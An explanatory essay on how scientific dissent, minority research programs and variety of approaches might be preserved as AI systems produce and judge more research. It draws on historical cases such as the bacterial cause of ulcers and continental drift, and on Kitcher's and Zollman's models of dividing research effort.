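# How to preserve dissent and diverse research approaches when AI dominates scientific output

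## Why science needs disagreement, and what changes when AI does most of the research

Researchers publish claims, others check them, and a field gradually settles on the ones that hold up. A field's consensus is the position that most competent judges in it accept at a given time. It lets doctors choose treatments and researchers build on earlier work without redoing it, and it is usually a better guide than the opinion of any one critic. But it is sometimes wrong, and then the correction tends to come from people who never shared it, or who were at least working on something else.

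A minority program is a sustained line of research that starts from assumptions most of the field rejects or ignores. Most of these programs fail, but a field without any has put all its effort behind its current best guess, and nobody can tell in advance how good that guess is.

AI systems produce a growing share of research results, and in some places they have begun to judge them. AI-led science is research in which AI systems produce most results and help choose and judge them. It is unclear whether minority research programs and serious criticism can survive in AI-led science, and what funders, editors, laboratory heads and designers of AI research systems could do to help.

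### Variety, dissent and answered criticism

People who worry about conformity in science often have different losses in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Variety of approaches means that researchers study a problem with different methods or starting assumptions. They can do this without disagreeing. Two battery laboratories may both think lithium cells are more promising, but one may still work on sodium because the lithium field is crowded.

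Dissent is the reasoned rejection of a claim, method or priority that the field accepts. Dissenters may use the same research approach as everyone else. A psychologist who thinks a famous effect is an artifact, for example, may run the usual experiment with more subjects. Dissenters can also object without disputing any result. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a central complaint in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) was that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

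An objection that nobody takes up changes nothing, however good it is. The philosopher Helen Longino uses the term "transformative criticism" for criticism that a community must answer and that can change what it believes. Scientists often fall short of this. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett review evidence that scholars from minority groups tend to make more innovative contributions, but that their colleagues take up those contributions less often.

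AI could increase the variety of research approaches while weakening dissent, or increase dissent while making it harder for scientists to respond. A company might set a thousand AI agents to try a thousand approaches to a disease, but there might be no dissent among them if they all worked from the same idea of what would count as a cure. A model might also write ten thousand competent objections to published papers, and no one would have time to reply.

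### How far AI has moved into research

How much changes depends on which parts of the work AI has taken over. Three stages are worth keeping apart.

When researchers use AI as a tool, they choose the question, decide which outputs to believe and draw the conclusions, while the model does tasks such as searching the literature or analyzing a dataset. Disagreement still happens among researchers, although the tool can influence what they choose to work on by making some work easier.

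When AI systems produce most results, people still decide what to ask and what to accept. The attention of competent readers becomes the scarce resource. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) is part of a series of essays by mathematicians and computer scientists whose premise is that AI makes papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work.

In fully AI-led science, AI systems produce research and also judge it by refereeing papers, ranking proposals or deciding which hypothesis gets the next experiment. A referee is useful largely because they do not share the author's blind spots. That advantage may be lost if the same model, or a closely related one, both writes and reviews a paper.

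Ross King, a computer scientist who built some of the first robot scientists, offers a finer scale with six levels of autonomy in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). At level 0, AI is an ordinary computational tool. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have set. At level 5, it finds important problems, invents new concepts and methods, and makes discoveries without human involvement. The scale measures how much people intervene in making discoveries but does not separately cover who judges them afterwards, which may matter more for the survival of dissent.

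Mathematics is furthest along. The research group Epoch AI tracks how many mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge AI use. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. But only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The counts also depend on authors disclosing their AI use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new submission in two branches of mathematics for a week in September to look for statements about AI use, partly to remind authors politely of their duty to report their methods.

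The typical mathematics paper of August 2026 was still human work, with AI at most as a tool, but on famous open problems AI is already the main producer of results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a summer in which AI models seemed to produce proofs of decades-old conjectures every week. It then describes OpenAI's announcement on September 8 that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote afterwards that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

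Laboratory sciences are some way behind. Self-driving laboratories, in which software picks the next experiment and robots carry it out, already make inorganic materials and redesign proteins, but people define the range of options they search. Systems such as Co-Scientist and Robin propose biomedical hypotheses but depend on people for much of the physical work. King judged that, as of August 2026, no system matched the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that systems rarely decided for themselves which problems were important.

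AI judges exist too, mostly inside research systems so far. Co-Scientist's agents debate and rank one another's hypotheses before a person sees the list. An earlier system, The AI Scientist, automates machine-learning studies from the first idea to a finished manuscript and a simulated peer review. If researchers read only the top-ranked hypotheses, AI judgment starts to shape what a field looks at, even if people still run its journals.

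### Decades of research in a few years

These stages might follow one another quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI that can substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

Their argument compares growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of computing hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the AI research workforce grows about 25-fold a year. While that workforce is tiny compared with the human one, total research effort hardly changes. But if the two are equal at the start of a year, at one unit each, then a year later human effort is roughly 1.04 units and AI effort is 25, so the total has grown from 2 to about 26.

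The calculation estimates research effort, not progress, and assumes that the trends last at least until AI matches human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the speed-up to be uneven, with the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They wrote this in March 2025, and the order in which fields had sped up by late 2026 fits it well. This is some evidence for their account of how AI speeds up research, but not for how large the speed-up will eventually be.

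The point most relevant to dissent is what they call asymmetric acceleration. Faster technology does not speed up human thought, learning or conversation, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. If technology advances ten times faster, people have about as little time to respond to a century of change as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly have political and social decisions in mind, but the point also applies to how scientists correct one another. Someone has to read a paper closely enough to see what is wrong with it, someone else has to repeat the experiment, and the people who believed the original claim have to change their minds. So far, all of this has happened at human speed. If a replication takes two years while the field moves ten times as fast as before, its result will arrive after the equivalent of twenty years of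 further work, much of which may rest on the claim being tested.

The slow pace of scientific consensus has also protected minority research programs, more or less by accident. When a field takes decades to settle a question, researchers with unpopular views have that time to collect evidence. If the majority's results accumulate within months, the field may treat the question as settled before a rival approach has been fairly tested, especially one that needs slow experiments.

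Some correction can speed up too. Software can check a formal proof without waiting for a referee, and an AI agent could rerun a statistical analysis overnight. In such cases, the gap between how fast results are produced and how fast they are corrected shrinks, perhaps to nothing. The gap remains where a check needs a physical experiment that can't be sped up, or where people have to understand an objection before they will act on it.

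### The worry about monocultures

Messeri and Crockett gave the best-known account of what could go wrong. They reviewed recent publications about AI in research and sorted the hopes they found into four roles. As Oracle, AI digests the literature and suggests hypotheses. As Surrogate, it stands in for data that are hard to collect, including answers from human subjects. As Quant, it analyzes datasets too large for people, and as Arbiter, it evaluates papers and proposals. Proponents hope each role will increase output and reduce bias. Messeri and Crockett worry about what happens if AI performs these roles well enough for everyone to adopt it.

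Messeri and Crockett borrow a comparison from farming. A monoculture, or a field planted with a single crop, is efficient, but one disease can destroy all of it. A scientific monoculture arises when one way of producing knowledge crowds out the alternatives, and they think AI encourages two such monocultures.

In a monoculture of knowing, researchers ask a narrower range of questions and use fewer methods. Researchers drift toward work that is cheap, fast and prestigious, and AI lowers the cost of some kinds of work much more than others, especially quantitative work aimed at prediction. A similar shift happened when online studies became popular in the social sciences. Questionnaires in which people describe themselves became more common, and direct measurements of behavior became rarer. This could happen without anyone deciding that behavior mattered less, because questionnaires are easy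 to put online.

A monoculture of knowers forms when a narrower range of people, or other minds, does the research. Messeri and Crockett define a standpoint as a perspective that comes from someone's social position, training and experience, and that can make certain things easier to see. They argue that scientists were once so alike that they mistook their shared standpoint for a neutral view, and that the mistake became visible only as different kinds of people became scientists. AI tools reflect the standpoints of their developers and training data. If these tools replace a varied group of researchers, people could again mistake a limited set of standpoints for a neutral view, especially since AI may seem more objective than human scientists.

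Either monoculture can occur without the other. A varied group of people might all take up the same AI-friendly questions, creating a monoculture of knowing that threatens the variety of approaches. A single model might instead work on a very wide range of questions while making the same assumptions in each. This monoculture of knowers mainly threatens dissent and criticism, because it removes the people who would have noticed a false assumption.

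Messeri and Crockett add that scientists may not notice the narrowing. They describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth," in which researchers believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. A large volume of new findings makes this easier to believe, and scientists don't get the usual warning sign, which is that a field stops producing results.

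Convergence might look like a case reported by Scientific American, in which two groups posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day, and both credited the same newly released OpenAI model with the core ideas. Simultaneous discovery is old, but Newton and Leibniz developed calculus separately, whereas these two groups had in effect consulted the same source. This is only one anecdote, and it is harmless because the proofs can be checked. In a field where checking is harder, two such papers could look like independent support for a claim while providing much weaker evidence.

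The part of the argument about questions and methods seems solid, because it needs only the assumption that researchers respond to how much money and effort work takes. It can also be tested, and an analysis of 41.3 million papers has since looked for the effect. The part about knowers is less certain. The evidence that varied teams solve problems better comes from teams of people, and how far AI models share one standpoint has to be measured. The claim about illusions rests on analogy, for instance with studies in which people who had searched the internet overestimated what they themselves knew. The article also dates from March 2024, before AI could do most of what it now does in mathematics. Messeri and Crockett anticipated this last objection. They argued that better models would not remove the danger, because it comes from how people trust and adopt the tools, and that more convincing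 tools might make it worse.

They also don't want scientists to give up AI. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett advises funders, editors and universities to keep a diverse portfolio, and says they may one day have to set aside resources for research that AI cannot do.

### The hope that AI will look where people do not

AI could also broaden research, because some of human science's blind spots come from limits that AI does not share, such as how much one person can read. In 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, although no publication had linked fish oil to the disease. The pieces of the hypothesis had already been published, but no specialist had read those papers together. King takes this as a sign that many more such hypotheses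 remain to be found, and expects AI to investigate systems too complicated for people to study unaided.

Another blind spot is an assumption that nobody thinks is worth checking. Physicists had long assumed that a certain class of gluon scattering amplitudes (quantities that give the probabilities of particle collisions) was zero in the simplest approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and university physicists showing that these amplitudes are not zero under special conditions. One OpenAI model conjectured the formula for the amplitudes and another proved it. The optimists have this kind of result in mind, but because it came from a collaboration, it doesn't show that a model would have identified the neglected assumption unprompted.

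AI may also make it easier to pursue minority research programs. A researcher who joins one may be risking their career, whereas an AI agent that spends a week on an unpopular hypothesis uses some computing time, and a laboratory could afford many such weeks.

AI also lowers the cost of testing popular hypotheses, and someone still has to choose which ones to test. King's own survey gives reasons for caution, because people mostly set the domain, goals and permitted actions of present systems, and a system can only discover what its way of representing the world allows it to express. The effect on minority programs also depends on whether we count their total output or their share of all research. Suppose that AI multiplies all research by ten while the share going to minority programs falls by half. Those programs then get five times as much work as before, which helps anyone who wants to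 know whether their ideas are right. But their share of the papers that a busy reader might pick up has halved, and readers have to see their work to respond to it.

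## Learning from minority programs that overturned a consensus

Arguments for protecting scientific dissent usually rely on a few episodes in which a small group was right and nearly everyone else was wrong. The two most famous concern the cause of stomach ulcers and the movement of continents. In both, the majority had better reasons for its view than popular accounts suggest, and the minority survived partly by luck.

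### The bacterial cause of ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. For most of the 20th century, doctors blamed ulcers on acid, often along with stress. The main cause turned out to be a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can kill.

Researchers saw bacteria in ulcerated stomachs as early as 1875. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces the history of the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. One early researcher blamed a common gut bacillus and another blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but later researchers could reproduce neither result. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but their study was small and inconclusive. Then in 1954 the gastroenterologist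 Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria. Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, even though Freedberg and Barron, whom Palmer cited, had stressed the need for a silver stain.

English-language journals published little research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's study, which is usually said to have ended a promising line of research. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from that decade. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those went into any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid". Their search would miss work in other languages.

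The older version of the story inspired a well-known network model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) repeats it in arguing for diverse teams of AI agents, and adds that small pockets of dissent kept the bacterial idea alive. It seems closer to the truth that the program died and two people in Perth, Australia, restarted it.

The majority's best argument was that ulcers could be treated by reducing acid. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt had shown that high acidity alone could produce ulcers, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Any bacteria in a biopsy could be contamination, or could have colonized tissue that was already damaged.

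The flexible endoscope came first, and in the 1970s it began to supply pathologists with fresh, well-preserved stomach tissue. In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed a blue line on the surface of an inflamed sample. In *The discovery and pathology of H pylori*, Warren (1999) recalls that colleagues did not agree that bacteria were present until a silver stain made them obvious, and then doubted that the bacteria mattered. He found it hard to explain why, if they did matter, nobody had reported them before.

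Barry Marshall joined in 1981 as a trainee who needed a research project and disliked another he was offered. The two studied 100 patients having endoscopies. Different departments coded the results separately so that nobody saw a patient's full record too early. Attempts to grow the bacteria failed in the first 34 cases, probably because technicians threw the plates away after two days. Over Easter 1982, the laboratory was busy with an outbreak, a plate stayed in the incubator longer, and colonies appeared.

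In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, Marshall and Warren (1984) reported that 55 of the 57 samples with bacteria showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer had the bacteria. Marshall and Warren thought the bacteria probably helped to cause ulcers, but rightly wrote that a study of this kind could not prove it. In *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach*, Rollason, Stone and Rhodes (1984) described 310 biopsies from Birmingham, England, and also found a link between the bacteria and gastritis, but none with ulcers. A careful gastroenterologist who read both papers had reason to wait for more evidence.

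The reception was still worse than the evidence deserved. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's (Thagard, 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*). The editor of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the 100-patient study but could not find reviewers who agreed that it was important, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005). Warren says this was resolved when the laboratory of Martin Skirrow, a British authority on a similar group of bacteria, repeated the work on a small scale and sent the results to the journal. The paper came out two weeks later.

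Marshall's work cost so little that money was never the main obstacle. In the Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist* (2008), Marshall says he got hospital tests for free as long as no department sent a bill, and received small sums from companies that made antibiotics. In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacterium and had severe gastritis ten days later. This showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, though he did not develop an ulcer.

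Sceptics could still say that ulcers came first and the bacteria moved in afterwards. To test this, researchers had to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988) reported a trial of 100 patients in which ulcers returned within a year in 21% of those who had lost the bacteria and 84% of those who had not. But the treatment that worked contained bismuth, which might have protected the stomach lining directly.

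An Austrian trial closed that gap. In *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole* (1993), all 104 patients took an acid-reducing drug, plus either two antibiotics or identical-looking placebos. Neither antibiotic acts on the stomach lining. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 4 of 50 patients on antibiotics and 42 of 49 on placebo. In February 1994, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient with the infection. NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) cites the fall in recurrence as the strongest evidence of causation, which it says had been hard to establish, partly because most infected people never get an ulcer.

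### Continental drift

The ulcer dispute took ten years from a serious paper to acceptance. Continental drift took more than fifty.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart, and he expanded the idea into a book in 1915. He pointed out that South America fits against Africa, and that the two continents have matching rock formations and fossils of animals that could not have swum an ocean. He also cited traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot.

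Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected continental drift. Their best argument was that nothing could push a continent through solid ocean floor. Wegener suggested tidal forces and a slight pull toward the equator, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that both were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that showed Greenland moving west by many meters a year, hundreds of times faster than it actually moves. Land bridges that had since sunk offered another explanation for the fossils, although they raised physical problems too. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that the missing mechanism cannot fully explain the rejection, because geologists had accepted other things, such as ice ages, before anyone could explain them. Moreover, by the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents in the hot rock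 below might carry the continents.

After Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, the idea of continental drift survived where local evidence made it useful, especially in the southern hemisphere. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had compared the rocks of Africa and South America in the field in 1923, with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, although most American geologists were hostile to the idea. In the 1950s, physicists in Britain who studied the magnetism of old rocks found that Europe and North America recorded different paths for the magnetic pole, which matched much better if the two continents had once been joined. These physicists had their own instruments and journals, and did not need geologists' approval to continue.

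The decisive evidence came from the seafloor, which the US Navy paid oceanographers to map after the Second World War for reasons unrelated to Wegener. Ships had found stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism in the rock of the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine, a graduate student at Cambridge, and his supervisor, Drummond Matthews, explained them in *Nature*. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, and as it cools it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If new floor keeps forming and moving away on both sides, the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other, and their widths should match the timing of the reversals. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea and submitted it earlier that year, but *Nature* rejected it, and so did a second journal, whose referee thought it better suited to cocktail parties.

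In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a magnetic profile across a ridge in the South Pacific that was almost perfectly symmetrical and matched the dates of magnetic reversals recorded in lava on land. They worked at the Lamont Geological Observatory, whose director doubted drift. Earthquake studies in 1967 and deep-sea drilling soon afterwards gave consistent results. By the end of the decade most earth scientists had accepted that the continents move, though they still argued about what drives the motion. The new theory removed Jeffreys's objection, because continents ride on moving plates rather than plowing through the seafloor.

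### Messenger RNA

The dispute over messenger RNA (mRNA) was mostly about research priorities. Cells use mRNA as a working copy of a gene to make a protein, so doctors might in principle inject it and let the body make its own medicine. Few biologists thought this was impossible, but many thought it was a poor bet because mRNA breaks down quickly and synthetic mRNA caused dangerous inflammation.

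Katalin Karikó worked on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania from 1989, failed repeatedly to win grants, and was demoted in 1995. She kept going because colleagues in other specialties gave her laboratory space. One of them was Drew Weissman, an immunologist with his own funding who wanted to make vaccines. They noticed that another kind of RNA, which cells chemically modify, caused little inflammation. In 2005 they reported that similar modifications largely stopped synthetic mRNA from provoking immune cells. A COVID-19 vaccine trial with some 43,000 participants, published in December 2020, convinced the wider field. In the trial, 8 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 162 on placebo. This result vindicated mRNA vaccines but gave much less support to Karikó's original hope of using mRNA to replace missing proteins.

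### Two programs that failed

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode. They had measured more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room. Within weeks, laboratories around the world repeated the experiment, and most found nothing. In November, a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence was not persuasive.

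Cold fusion failed despite being funded. Utah gave it $5 million, and Toyota paid for a laboratory in France until 1998. Google later spent about $10 million on a new attempt by about thirty researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no sign of cold fusion.

Peter Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and that drug use caused AIDS. He had tenure, a large federal grant and a seat in the National Academy of Sciences, whose journal published his argument. One of his main points was that HIV failed the classic tests for showing that a microbe causes a disease. Marshall's critics had made much the same argument, and on paper the two objections look about equally good.

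The evidence went against Peter Duesberg, who argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. In 1995, Sarah Darby and colleagues reported death rates among British men with severe hemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. The rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 a year among the uninfected but had reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92 among the infected. From 1996, drug combinations that suppress the virus sharply reduced AIDS deaths. Duesberg did not change his mind, and in 2000 he sat on an advisory panel of South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, whose government was delaying antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay.

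### What famous successes leave out

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some filter while ignoring the rest. Marshall, Wegener and Karikó are famous because they were right. Suppose ten minority programs in a century overturn a consensus. The history books will contain the same ten stories whether the field had a hundred minority programs or a hundred thousand, but the chance that the next dissenter is right would be one in ten in the first case and one in ten thousand in the second. To estimate that chance, someone would have to list every minority program that existed at some date, including the dull ones, and follow them all.

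The filter also hides true ideas that were never accepted. Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited* describes a Greek physician who may have found the bacterial cause of ulcers before Marshall and Warren. He treated patients with antibiotics from 1958 but did not persuade the profession. Marshall's *A Brief History of the Discovery of Helicobacter pylori* mentions a successful Chinese trial of an antibiotic for ulcers and several other near misses. Had Warren taken a job elsewhere, this work might have remained obscure for much longer, and nobody would have counted the bacterial theory as a loss. So the famous cases also cannot show that science eventually corrects itself.

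Survivors also tell much of the history. Radomski and colleagues trace the story about Palmer mainly to Warren and Marshall themselves.

### Conditions for survival, and what AI does to them

The cases are more useful for a narrower purpose, which is to see what an unpopular idea needs if it is to get a fair test. A funder or laboratory head could ask:

- Can someone work on it without first convincing the field? Warren had a hospital post, Vine was a student, and Karikó had colleagues with space.
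- Are the first tests cheap, or can they use material that others collect anyway, such as biopsies or naval surveys?
- Can people still find the old observations that do not fit, with enough detail to see how someone made them?
- Is there a competent judge outside the field, as Skirrow was?
- Can one editor or funder say yes when most reviewers say no?
- Is there a test that opponents would accept, and will somebody pay for it?

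Cold fusion and Duesberg also met most of these conditions, so meeting them does not show whether a dissenter is right. The conditions only help an idea reach the point where evidence can settle the question.

If AI runs the literature search, the old observations should become much easier to find. A system that had read everything in 1955 could have noticed that Palmer used the wrong stain and that a paper in his own references warned against it. Whether it would have mentioned this depends on the question. If asked what causes ulcers, it would probably have summarized the literature faithfully and answered acid and stress. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a similar worry, that an AI with late 19th-century evidence would have declared powered flight impossible. They think teams of differently minded agents can avoid this. But even such teams have a problem if they all search the same archive,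 because many papers in it repeat the story about Palmer and very few dispute it.

Review by AI looks more dangerous. Vine and Matthews published an idea that two journals had rejected when Morley submitted it, and Marshall and Warren needed a reviewer willing to check their claim firsthand. Human review is inconsistent, so a dissenter can benefit from trying again elsewhere. If most journals and funders used the same model, a second submission would often get the same verdict as the first. Letting editors overrule the model would restore some of the protection, provided they have time to read what it rejected.

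Automation could help or hinder experiments like these. Cheap automated tests would have suited Warren, and a robot could have tried ten incubation times at once. But a robot programmed to discard plates after 48 hours would also have discarded the ones that grew the bacteria because they were left over Easter. Marshall's free tests depended on spare capacity that nobody was measuring, and an automated laboratory that prices every run and ranks it by expected value has no such capacity unless its owner sets some aside. Automation would change the final step, the clinical trial, least. The Austrian trial had to wait a year to see whose ulcers came back, and a faster laboratory would not have shortened that wait.

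## Deciding how much effort unpopular approaches should get

The ulcer and continental drift cases suggest that a field should keep some people working on ideas it thinks are wrong, but a funder can't tell from them how many. Philosophers of science have tried to work this out with simple mathematical models of the division of cognitive labor, which is how a research community divides its effort among competing approaches. The models leave out nearly everything about real laboratories, but they are useful for showing what the answer depends on, and some of those factors change when AI makes labor cheap.

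### What one more unit of work adds

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so each sensibly chooses X-rays and nobody tries model building. They never find the structure, because only model building would have worked.

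The chemists should have asked how much one more worker would add to each approach. If ninety-nine people are already taking X-rays, a hundredth would add very little. That person might add more by being the first to build models, even if model building is less promising.

Suppose that exactly one of two approaches is right: A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. On the right approach, n units of work find the answer with probability 1 − e^(−n/20), which means that each unit has roughly a 5% chance of finding it if the earlier ones have not. On the wrong approach, no amount of work helps. If a laboratory has 100 units and gives n of them to A, its chance of success is

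0.9 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) + 0.1 × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/20)).

Putting all the effort into A gives a 0.894 probability of success. The best split, about 72 to 28, raises this to 0.951 and cuts the risk of failure by more than half.

The split of 72 and 28 can be derived by allocating the work one unit at a time. The first units should all go to A. But each unit that fails to find the answer is evidence against A, and after about 44 failures the odds in A's favor have fallen from nine-to-one to even. From then on a unit is worth as much on B as on A, so the remaining 56 should be divided equally, 28 to each. A's head start of 44 units is 20 × ln(0.9/0.1), which follows from Kitcher's general formula.

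The head start is the same size at any budget. A laboratory with fewer than 44 units should spend nothing on B. With 1,000 units, A still gets its 44 and the two approaches split the other 956 equally, which gives A about 522 and B about 478. Cheap AI labor therefore raises the share of effort that a long shot deserves, in this case from nothing to almost half.

If B got only 100 of the 1,000 units, the chance of success would already be 0.9993, and the other 378 would add less than one in a thousand. The 478 therefore shouldn't be taken too literally, and a laboratory with other work to do should stop well before reaching it. The safer conclusion is that B should get enough work for its failure to be informative, perhaps 100 units here, which is easy to afford when labor is cheap.

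By contrast, *Division of labor enables efficient collective decision-making under uncertainty* (2026) models animal-like groups searching for food and finds that larger groups need proportionally fewer scouts, because extra scouts mostly bring back information the group already has. But a scout only has to learn whether conditions are good and tell the others, whereas the people working on B have to solve the problem themselves. Where a small pilot study can show whether B is worth pursuing, the foraging model is probably the better guide, and B's share can shrink as the field grows.

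### When the example breaks down

The example assumes that returns diminish from the first unit of work. If each unit added the same amount until an approach was exhausted, B should get work only after A was exhausted.

Some approaches also achieve little until enough people work on them. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Suppose each approach needs 200 units to reach full potential. With only 100 units available, putting everything on A gives a 0.45 chance of success, while the earlier best split of 72–28 gives 0.27. A funder who splits a small budget for the sake of variety may be wasting it. With 1,000 units, both approaches can get the 200 they need.

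B may also be one of many long shots. If ten approaches share the same 0.1 probability, each has a 1% chance of being right. With 100 units of work, A should get about 91 and each long shot less than one, and spreading the work this way raises the chance of success by only about 0.001. With 1,000 units, A should get about 173 and each long shot about 83. The long shots together should then get 83% of the work, although each gets only about 8%. Someone also has to draw up the list of approaches, a step the model leaves out.

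In AI-led science, the most doubtful assumption is that each unit is an independent attempt, because a thousand runs of one model may keep trying the same few things. If ten runs are worth only one independent attempt, 1,000 runs are worth 100, and the best division returns to 72% and 28%. How strongly cheap labor favors unpopular approaches therefore depends on how varied the labor is, as well as how much of it there is.

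### Ambition as a way of spreading effort

Most scientists choose their own approach, so Kitcher asked whether a good split could arise without anyone planning it. He replaced the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who care only about winning a prize, and assumed that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. Crowding then makes an approach less attractive, because each person on it has a smaller chance of winning. With enough scientists, the number on each approach ends up roughly proportional to its chance of being right.

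The table applies this to A and B, with one worker for each unit of work. The figures are chances of success.

| Workers | All on A | Best split | Everyone seeks the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.894 | 72 to 28: 0.951 | 100 to 0: 0.894 |
| 300 | 0.900 | 172 to 128: 0.9997 | 281 to 19: 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 522 to 478: over 0.9999 | 901 to 99: 0.999 |

With 100 workers, ambition leads nobody to switch to B, because someone who left A would have about a 0.5% chance of the prize, against 0.9% for staying. The first person to switch improves their chances only once there are about 185 workers. With 1,000, ambition leads to a result very close to the best possible, although far fewer people work on B than in the best division of workers.

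Ambition can fail to draw researchers to neglected approaches in large communities too, if progress needs a critical mass. One person who leaves the popular approach for a neglected one achieves nothing alone, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

In practice, the prize is usually credit for being first, and the runner-up gets little or nothing. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this custom as a way to allocate resources among research programs for society's benefit. *Novelty versus Replicability* (Romero, 2017) objects that this explanation assumes published findings hold up, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from checking them. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) adds that who gets the credit also depends on how news travels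 through the scientific community, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

Romero's objection seems the more serious one for AI-led science. In the example, everyone can recognize a right answer. That is realistic for a formal proof, but in a field where many first results are wrong, the race that sends people to B also leaves nobody to check whether A has really succeeded.

### Keeping variety alive for long enough

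Kitcher's selfish scientists work on approaches they do not believe in. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) examines what happens when honest scientists, who always pursue the approach they think is best, share their results.

Four medical researchers are considering a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it more likely than not, so only they try it, and by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. The four then meet and correctly update these probabilities to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody tries the new treatment, and since work on the old one produces no evidence about the new one, the mistake is permanent. This would happen 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability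 at 0.56 and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every scientist saw everyone's results, and in others each saw only two neighbors' results. The poorly connected groups took longer but were more likely to settle on the better treatment, because a run of unlucky results could not discourage everyone at once.

Stubbornness can also prolong exploration. If scientists start with strong opinions, a few bad results won't change their minds, and somebody keeps testing the new treatment. If their opinions are weak and results spread quickly, exploration ends too early. But Zollman found in 2010 that a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. The aim is therefore transient diversity, in which different approaches survive long enough for each to be tested before the community converges. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*,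 Zollman warns that this diversity should not last so long that it prevents convergence.

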